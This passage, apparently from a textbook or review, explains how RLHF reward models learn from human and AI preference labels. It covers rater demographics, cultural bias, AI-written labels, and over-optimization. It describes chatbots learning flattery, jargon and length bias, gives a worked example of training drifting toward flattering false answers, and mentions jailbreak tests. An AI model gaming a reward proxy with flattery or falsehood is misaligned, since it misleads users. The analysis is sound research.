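The result is still favourable to the AI. Retention did not fall, even though recruiters who make more offers might accept weaker candidates. A later version of the paper by Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Among the firm's recruiters, 48% had predicted lower retention after AI interviews and only 13% had predicted higher retention.

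The agent seems to have helped by asking questions more consistently. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of those run by humans. But 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected another 7%. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average.

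Random assignment made the two groups of applicants similar at the start, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of interview without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. The experiment did not test the recruiters' judgment, because recruiters made the final decision in both groups. A model trained to copy their offers would learn their impressions, just as Aspiring Minds' model learned the impressions of its raters. PSG could train a model on retention instead, but it has that label only for the people it hired, and staying a month in a call centre is a rough proxy for doing the job well.

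*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

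## Human ratings of chatbot answers and the people who give them

Companies that build chatbots pay people to grade answers, much as Aspiring Minds did for job interviews. Developers first train a language model to continue text from the internet. They then usually train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second program scores highly. The raters' choices are the proxy label for the target, which is roughly what the chatbot's users would prefer, or what would help them.

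### From comparisons to a score

A rater reads a question and two answers, a and b, and picks one. The second program, the reward model, gives each answer a score r, and developers fit it by assuming that

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores 1 point higher, 73% of raters should prefer it, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88% should. If a share p of many raters chose answer a, its fitted score minus the other answer's is log(p / (1 − p)).

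Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the first of two answers.

| | Share from group A | Share from group B | Prefer the first answer | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80% | 20% | 70% | +0.85 |
| Users | 20% | 80% | 40% | −0.41 |

The population term is 70 − 40 = +30 points, and training pushes the chatbot toward the answer most users like less. A test on held-out ratings from the same pool would again give 70% and show no error.

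Training can also make a chatbot almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. Suppose 70% prefer the first of two answers. Developers penalize the chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour, and the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of giving the first answer instead of the second by exp(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used a β of 0.02, which makes the factor more than a billion billion. Real training stops far short of that, but the method does not aim to make the chatbot give the first answer 70% of the time.

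The reward model's input includes the question and the answers but not the rater, so the same input has a different outcome among users than among raters, which is a conditional shift. If the developers had recorded each rater's group, they could have fitted a difference of +1.39 for A and −0.85 for B. The change from raters to users would then be only a covariate shift, which they could correct by reweighting the groups.

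### What pooling does when the groups are hidden

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the rating. They prove that with plentiful data on randomly chosen pairs of answers, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative.

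The rule does not account for how much people care. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of the students who rate it come from well-off families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit by one point for each of the 80% of students who are well off and raises it by twenty points for each of the other 20%. The average benefit rises by 3.2 points, but the reward model scores the answer with the information 1.39 lower than the answer without it.

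The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Most raters prefer a to b, but the reward model ranks b first because b wins 70% of its comparisons on average (40% against a and 100% against c), while a wins 60% against each alternative. Without c, the model would rank a first.

Pooling is harmless if differences between raters act like random noise with the same spread for every answer, because the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Developers need further information, such as who the raters were or how strongly they felt.

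### Who the raters have been

OpenAI's 2022 paper describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and 19 of them answered an anonymous survey. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with 5% each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. These percentages fit a total of 18 people, with 22% being four people, 17% three and 5% one. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and almost 90% had a degree.

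The raters were not mainly Westerners, but they were not typical of their countries either. OpenAI chose them partly for agreeing with its own researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, using a loose cutoff of 75% agreement. As with the interview graders, such a rule can exclude people who hold a minority view. The selected contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group who had not taken the screening test, so the screening did not produce an unusually uniform team.

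Raters would agree 72.6% of the time if every pair of answers split them about 84 to 16. No single set of scores could then predict more than about 84% of their choices. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it is hard to tell where the contractors disagreed.

OpenAI acknowledged that the model had learned preferences from its researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions, and from its customers, who wrote most of the prompts. The first people on the customer waiting list were OpenAI employees.

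Later models came with less detail about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or the work that followed it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that most human preference datasets since InstructGPT have not reported demographics. Anthropic's early crowd workers were largely white and agreed with one another 63% of the time, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Public datasets have improved, as the table shows. Its last two rows are research collections described below.

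| Preference data | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | rankings of 4 to 9 answers for 33,000 prompts | under 4% |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

By January 2024, people in 193 countries could use OpenAI's products and send feedback on them, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). This shows how widely the products were available, but not how many users lived in each country. To reweight ratings to match its users, a developer would need counts of both its users and its raters by country, language and type of request.

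### Ratings from people born in 75 countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 English speakers recruited in late 2023, including samples meant to represent the US and the UK. Participants talked to 21 language models, mostly about their values or about topics that divide people in their country. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made an answer good. The dataset links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

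The models' ranking depended on where the raters came from. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. But people also disagreed when they asked about the same thing. In one cluster of participants who had all asked whether God exists, the seven religious and seven irreligious people liked different answers.

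Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew 100 people at random from the US sample, found the model those people rated highest, and looked at how everyone else had rated it. When all 100 were men, their choice tended to suit the whole US sample less well than a representative group's choice. When all 100 were white, their choice suited non-white participants less well than a representative group's choice, even though average satisfaction across the whole sample was slightly higher.

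When the most popular model in the US sample appeared with three others, it was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some of that disagreement is noise, since the same model can give one person a good answer and another a poor one. The simulation also involved choosing between finished models, so it gives only indirect evidence of what would happen if a developer trained a model on one group's ratings.

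### National opinions before and after training

Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after the whole process of turning them into chatbots. They used 245 questions from international opinion surveys that people in the US, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. For each question, they measured how closely a model's probabilities for the possible answers matched the spread of answers in each country, with 100% meaning a perfect match. The table shows how much better Meta's Llama 2 matched the US than three other countries.

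| Compared with | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | +0.3 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | +1.4 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | +3.5 | +6.0 |

The other three chatbots they tested moved in the same direction. Germany and Australia did not lose ground to the US.

These changes are modest and are weak evidence about raters. Llama 2 Chat was the only one of the four chatbots trained on human preferences; the other three learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4. Meta did not release the version of Llama 2 that had been trained on example answers but not yet on ratings, so the shift could have come from the example answers rather than the ratings. The results show that turning a model into a chatbot can bring it closer to American opinion, but they do not show that American raters are the cause.

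### Answers the raters never see

Recruiting different raters will not help if none of the answers they are shown is one they would prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta project, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each in their own language. The researchers had edited three of the four answers to express different values. For most requests, the edits used one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional and religious versus secular, or security versus self-expression.

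People in every country varied widely in their values, but almost all of the 21 language models' answers in English fell on the secular and self-expressive side. The range of values in the models' answers covered only 41% of the participants.

That 41% is probably too low. The main analysis excluded every case in which a participant chose the fourth answer, an unedited one from a Llama model, so it missed some of the times people preferred what a model normally writes. Each person's position is also based on only about seven choices per contrast. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone choosing at random among the edited answers would typically end up 0.15 from the middle, so some of the variation among people is noise. Neither problem affects the finding that the models resembled one another.

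Developers usually collect preferences by having a model generate several answers independently. When the researchers sampled four answers this way from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security. Preference data are therefore selective labels, because raters can judge only the answers a model has written. If a rater wants a religious reply to a message about grief but sees four secular ones, they can only pick the best secular reply.

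To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. They then built training sets from PRISM's prompts, using GPT-4o instead of human raters to choose whichever answer better expressed a given value. Fine-tuning on independently generated answers barely moved a model toward that value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the training set used the deliberately varied answers, the fine-tuned model beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning on this data can move a model toward a value, but it doesn't show whether people who hold that value would be happier with the result.

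Zhang and colleagues used the same method to collect Community Alignment, with raters in the five countries who earned $28 to $90 an hour. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree.

### Reward models for a country or a person

If raters differ, a developer could fit a separate reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The method starts with a general reward model and trains it further on the PRISM ratings from one country. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it first drops comparisons where the general model already agrees with the local rater, since these provide little information about the country. It then gives less weight to comparisons where the two disagree strongly, on the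 theory that these are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views.

The table shows how often each version predicted the choices of other participants from the same country, averaged over the seven countries. OpenAssistant is an older, smaller reward model, and Tülu 3 is a newer one.

| Training | Starting from OpenAssistant | Starting from Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
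| Ordinary fine-tuning on the country's ratings | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filter and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The best version beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points with the older model and by 0.15 points with the newer one. On the newer model, all the local training together added less than half a point to the general model's score. The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points comes from Mexico alone. A country could be included with just over 20 participants, and only 15% of them went into the test set, so its score may be based on three or four people.

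In the worked example, the weighting cancels out group B's preference for the second answer. The general model scores the first answer 0.85 higher, so the method multiplies each group B choice of the second by exp(−0.85), or 0.43, and leaves choices of the first at full weight. Since 70% of the group pick the second answer, the weighted totals are 0.70 × 0.43 = 0.30 for the second and 0.30 for the first. The fitted difference is therefore zero, when it should be −0.85. Adding the filter causes the opposite error, because it drops every vote for the first answer and makes the group look unanimous.

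Oh and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores with national answers to opinion surveys and found much larger gains. Similarity rose by about nine points for Chile, Mexico and Canada and fell slightly for Australia. They had limited this test to countries where their method had done best on PRISM, so the average gain would probably be smaller in other countries.

They warn that countries are not uniform, and Meta's survey supports this, since each of the five countries had many people in all four combinations of the two value contrasts. A reward model for India would have the same pooling problem within India. If an Indian company's customers were mostly young people in cities, nationally representative ratings could still fail to reflect their preferences.

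Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn each user's preferences individually. The case for this is strongest where people want opposite things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user, while separate scores for each user could satisfy both.

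Gârbacea says personalization would help people with unusual preferences without making things worse for the majority, but that holds only if the system learns each person's preferences correctly from little data. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Even a simple habit, such as how often someone picks the longer answer, can be estimated only to within about 22 percentage points from 19 comparisons and about 12 from 67. A user with ordinary tastes could get a worse chatbot because of a few unusual choices.

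Results so far suggest that predicting individual users' preferences is hard. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this, the best general-purpose model scored below 76% in every subject area, and a standard reward model fine-tuned on the data scored between 58% and 61%. *P-GenRM* (2026), which builds several scoring schemes for each user, improved on the previous best method by an average of 2.77% with a smaller model and 1.99% with a larger one. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalization on the LaMP benchmark, but LaMP tests tasks such as writing text for a particular person, which may be easier to personalize than a reward.

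Personal rewards also carry risks a shared one does not. A system tailored to what a person likes to hear could flatter or manipulate them, and it would need to store intimate information to do so. Gârbacea proposes letting tone, length and level of detail vary freely, letting answers on sensitive or value-laden topics vary only with safeguards, and keeping facts and safety rules the same for everyone. This division is sensible, but someone still has to decide which disputed claims count as facts, and people in different countries may disagree about that too.

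### Questions with right answers

For many requests, it matters little where the rater lives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives an example from PRISM in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another correctly answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the participant preferred the correct answer. PRISM's participants largely agreed on how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15. They agreed less on how important it was for a chatbot to reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

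Evidence from Indonesia supports the same conclusion. For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) had native speakers write 522 prompts in Indonesian and compare five models' answers to each. Reward models not trained specifically for Indonesian still predicted about 72% of the preferences. One of the best, R3 14B, scored 83% on mathematics, 80% on creative writing and only 50% on translation. This suggests that its main weakness was its command of the language, since differences in cultural taste should have lowered its creative writing score the most. But the raters were judging relevance and fluency, and they came from a narrow part of Indonesian society, so the test would have missed many disagreements about values.

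The error from unrepresentative raters is therefore likely to be small for arithmetic and larger for questions about religion, family or politics. An average over all requests can hide the larger errors, just as a small average error hid the overcharging of poor households in Kenya.

### Earlier training and written instructions

Some differences in how well a model works for different groups of users arise before anyone compares two answers. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Nigerian and Indian English, and asked them to work out the secret word. The original Mistral model got about 8% right in all three dialects. After supervised fine-tuning, one version gained 29.3 percentage points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. Later training on preferences changed the scores much less, so recruiting more Nigerian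 and Indian raters for that stage would have left most of the gap in place.

A reward model's biases may also not carry over to the chatbot. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model behind the chatbot Starling to score answers naming different countries, for questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of 21 countries closely matched their popularity among American adults in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But the chatbot trained with it ranked countries much as the original Mistral model had. The researchers' explanation is that such questions hardly appeared in the reinforcement learning, so the training didn't change the chatbot's answers to them. The reward model's biases could have more effect on topics that come up often.

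Written instructions can also affect ratings a great deal. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and it suspects that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions. OpenAI also reminded contractors in the instructions that "football" need not mean the American game, which is an easy way to correct one error that comes from who the raters are without changing the raters. PRISM's participants received no such guidance, so their ratings probably differ more from person to person than those collected by a company with detailed rules. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions could also shift ratings systematically, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

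The clearest figures on the effect of raters' instructions come from Anthropic's dataset. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each half and tested both on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness. The two halves also contain different conversations, so the instructions may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is far larger than any difference between countries in the studies above.

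A reward model trained on both halves together scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The hidden context here was the instruction raters received, not who they were. To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. The range is wide where ratings conflict. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary judgments of helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method needs no record of who the raters were or what instructions they had. It would also make a chatbot avoid any answer that a minority of raters strongly disliked, which is useful when the answer is dangerous but could keep the chatbot from answering on subjects where people simply disagree.

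## Preference labels written by AI models

Paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model do it instead. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a public dataset this way that researchers still use. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets and collected answers to each from four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. To keep the grades consistent, the researchers showed GPT-4 all four answers at once, gave it a written standard for each grade, and required it to explain its grades. Four graded answers make up to six pairs, and the whole dataset has 340,025 pairs. A reward model can learn from these pairs just as it learns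 from human choices.

GPT-4 was in the pool itself, so it graded one of its own answers in about a quarter of the sets.

With human raters, part of the error, the population term, arose because the raters and the users were different people. GPT-4's grade for an answer doesn't depend on who the users are, so the population term is zero and the whole error is a proxy term, the difference between GPT-4's grades and users' preferences. Developers can produce whatever cases they like, but the labels all reflect one narrow source of judgment, as they did for the invented patients used to train Watson for Oncology.

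### How often GPT-4 agrees with people

Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs of answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another 56.1% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority vote in 68.6% of pairs, and individual students matched a majority vote in 60% to 63%. These last two figures are not fully comparable, because each student was compared with the majority of GPT-4 and the other two students.

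Still, GPT-4's label predicted a student's opinion about as well as another student's label did. This is the main argument for AI labels, along with their low cost and the prospect that they will improve as models do. The reward models' results also support AI labels. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's grades predicted human choices in four older datasets 66.8% of the time. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%, but that data came from the same sources as three of the four tests. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the human data made almost no difference (65.1% without it and 65.2% with it).

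Average agreement can hide large errors. The researchers also trained a chatbot with these labels and compared its answers with those of older OpenAI models on three sets of prompts. Overall, the chatbot won 67.3% of the time when GPT-4 judged and 64.3% when people did. On one set, however, its win rate was 61.0% with GPT-4 and 46.3% with people, while on another it was 57.1% with GPT-4 and 68.1% with people. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, they mostly cancelled in the average. Each set had fewer than 100 pairs, so some of the difference is chance.

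AI labels are also more consistent, which is useful when the rater is right. When many people rate answers, their individual biases partly average out, but a bias in GPT-4 can affect all 340,025 pairs in the same direction. Collecting more of its labels only makes that bias easier for a reward model to learn. Cui and colleagues warn that language models can favour an answer for its position, length or style.

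### Flattery, length and jargon

Open reward models often learn from a mixture of datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the strongest ones in 2025 used version 0.2 of a collection from the developer Skywork, which has about 80,000 pairs taken from HelpSteer2, OffsetBias, WildGuard and other sets. Others learn directly from a larger model. *mR3* (2025) describes a family of multilingual reward models trained with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, as the teacher. The best of them averaged 85.04% on tests of preference, 0.91 points more than GPT-OSS-120B, so a model that learns from AI labels can be more accurate than its teacher.

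Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork collection for bias toward length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A long answer may score well because it contains more, so the researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the trait, for example by padding it, and then rewrote that version to remove the trait. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting were present in both.

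Each trait had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. For four of the traits, the judges were raters in the United States and the United Kingdom who were paid $1 per judgment. At that price, a single judgment on every pair in UltraFeedback would cost about $340,000, which helps explain the appeal of GPT-4. For vagueness, where the questions concerned research on language processing, the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

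On average, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of the evaluations. The rate was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too, and it exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

The overall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well the raters agreed. On length, 71.9% of their votes matched the majority, and on flattery 74.1% did. Three people choosing at random between two answers would reach about 75%, since at least two of them always match. For these two traits, the majority vote on any one pair was therefore little better than noise, and no reward model could have predicted it reliably. Totals across all the pairs are more informative. People chose the longer answer 33.7% of the time, and the reward models 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The raters agreed much better on vagueness (85.7%), but they were the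 researchers, who knew what the experiment was testing.

The researchers also used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time and the reward models slightly less often than people. Flattery may therefore be a bigger problem when a chatbot writes the labels than the reward models' results suggest.

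To find where the habits came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, technical language may accompany expert answers, and a reward model that learns this association will also reward jargon that adds nothing. However, the evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not train reward models on data with and without the imbalance.

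To test a correction, the researchers took pairs of answers in which neither had a given trait, had GPT-4o add the trait to the worse answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such examples per trait. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

| Trait | Change in conflict with people, in points | 95% range |
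|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the first two changes are clearly more than chance. The small increases for flattery and lists make sense, because the reward models had not overvalued either trait and the new examples trained them to penalize both anyway. Developers who use this method need to know how much people like a trait before training against it.

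### Moving to another dataset

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether reward models trained on a weaker model's labels also work on other preference datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness, including UltraFeedback, and three about harmlessness. They split each training set in two, trained a small model on the original labels in one half, used it to relabel the other half, and trained a larger model on the new labels. This setup simulates a future in which people, or the models they trust, have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

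On new examples from the same dataset, the larger model was on average 1.0 point less accurate than an equally large model trained on the original labels. On other datasets of the same kind, it was 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on those datasets' own labels. Le and colleagues split that loss into two parts by comparing both models with a third, trained on the first dataset's original labels. The table gives the average and one of the worst cases, in which a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 predicted choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

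| Source of the loss | Average, in points | HelpSteer3 to Anthropic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Change of dataset | 5.2 | 11.7 |
| Weaker model's labels | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Total | 6.4 | 18.2 |

On average, most of the loss would have occurred even with the original labels. Le and colleagues reduced the part due to weak labels to 0.2 points by penalizing large changes to the larger model's internal representations during training, but the loss from changing datasets remained.

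They caution that their experiment cannot identify what caused that loss, because the datasets differ in their questions, the style and source of their answers, their rating procedures and their raters' standards. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 could fail on Anthropic's data because the raters wanted different things (a conditional shift), or only because its training data contained few answers that short (a covariate shift).

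The study's full results also allow a comparison that favours AI labels. HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's data contain human choices, while UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's. The table shows how well 8-billion-parameter models trained on each dataset's original labels predicted the human choices. Each cell gives the figure for Llama first, then Qwen.

| Training labels | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic's data |
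|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 79.3%, 79.2% | 72.6%, 71.3% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 71.3%, 69.7% | 64.7%, 63.0% |
| The other human dataset | 67.8%, 65.4% | 61.0%, 58.4% |

In all four comparisons, GPT-4's labels predicted people's choices better than labels from a different group of people did. This may be due more to the variety of questions and models in UltraFeedback than to GPT-4's judgment. Human labels are therefore not necessarily closer to users' wishes than AI labels are. Labels from the same group as the people whose choices were being predicted were more accurate than both, by about 8 to 14 points.

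### Languages other than English

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English test of reward models into 23 languages. Each of its roughly 2,900 items has a question, a better answer and a worse one. Language models that judged answers in writing lost about 3% of their accuracy on average outside English. Reward models that produce only a score lost more than 8%, and the worst lost over 13%. One reward model, based on Qwen 2, picked the better answer 75.4% of the time in Spanish but only 60.5% in Greek and 60.9% in Hindi. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

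The losses were largest in casual chat and smallest in reasoning, where the better answer is usually the correct one. Translation errors may account for some of the losses, since the models did better on better translations. Google Translate produced the translations, and people then checked them.

The test also treats the answer preferred in English as the better one in every language. It measures whether a reward model makes the same choice in Greek as in English, but not whether Greek speakers would prefer that choice. A reward model could score 100% and still apply English speakers' preferences in every language.

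*CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, Skywork's second-generation reward model and a recent Qwen model, both beat the 2024 results. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examines a different fault, in which AI evaluators give higher scores in languages with less training data. As with generous interview graders, raising every score in a language by the same amount would matter only if answers had to pass a fixed cutoff. Worse answers would then pass in Hindi than in English.

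### How training changes the answers

A reward model learns from answers that earlier models wrote, then scores the answers of a chatbot that is being trained to get higher scores. As training changes the chatbot, the reward model has to judge answers that are less and less like the ones it learned from. This differs from lending, where the credit model does not write the loan applications it scores.

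UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models, which may not include the chatbot being trained, so the answers may differ from the chatbot's own. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore measures a reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers separately from its accuracy on the chatbot's.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this as a covariate shift, because only the mix of answers changes. Given enough data, a reward model flexible enough to represent people's preferences exactly could remain accurate after the shift. Real reward models can't represent them exactly, and training makes them most accurate on the kinds of answers that were common at the start, so even unlimited comparisons of those answers may not lead to the best chatbot. Ackermann and colleagues credit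 Fluri and colleagues (2025), among others, with tracing the problem to this shift.

The shortfall from the best achievable result is called regret. As with the one overrated reply in a thousand, a tiny average error can cause a great deal of it, depending on how far training goes. Suppose a chatbot starts out giving three kinds of answer:

- Careful answers, half of the total, have a true value of 1 and a score of 1.
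- Dull answers, 49.9% of the total, have a true value of 0 and a score of 0.
- Flattering but false answers, 0.1% of the total, have a true value of −1 and a score of 3.

The reward model is wrong only about the last kind, so its average error on the chatbot's original answers is 0.004. With the usual penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller β lets training change the probabilities more.

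| Training | Flattering answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| β = 0.5 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.3 | 60.3% | 2.19 | −0.22 |
| β = 0.2 | 97.8% | 2.96 | −0.96 |

As training continues, the score keeps rising, but the true value rises and then collapses. Training mostly replaces dull answers with careful ones at first, then replaces careful answers with flattering ones. Adding more examples of the chatbot's original answers would be an inefficient way to fix this, because only one in a thousand is flattering.

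### Measuring over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, measured the same rise and fall in real models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its choices, then optimized answers against those smaller models.

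One way to optimize is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. For best-of-n, the true reward followed

R = d(a − bd)

where a reflects the early gains and b the growing damage from errors. The true reward therefore peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to its starting level at d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more data both raised the peak.

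Random error alone would not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, the true reward would then rise by half as much as the score, and it would never fall. The same arithmetic shrank the estimates in Kenya's premium formula. The true reward can fall only if the errors grow among the highest-scoring answers, as the errors for flattery do in the example.

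*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix it and may have made it worse.

Updating the reward model during training is more promising. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to those whose answers the chatbot has become more likely to write. For example, a pair counts double if the chatbot is now four times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the other. This method needs no new labels, and it beat standard training on summarization and chat. It cannot help much with kinds of answers that are almost absent from the original data, because a few comparisons would carry nearly all the weight. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant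 Reward Models* (2025) also reports better results from repeatedly adapting the reward model to the chatbot's latest answers.

The alternative is to collect more comparisons, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified setting that the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once M is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%. Allowing more divergence without more data risks over-optimization, so K should grow only as fast as log M.

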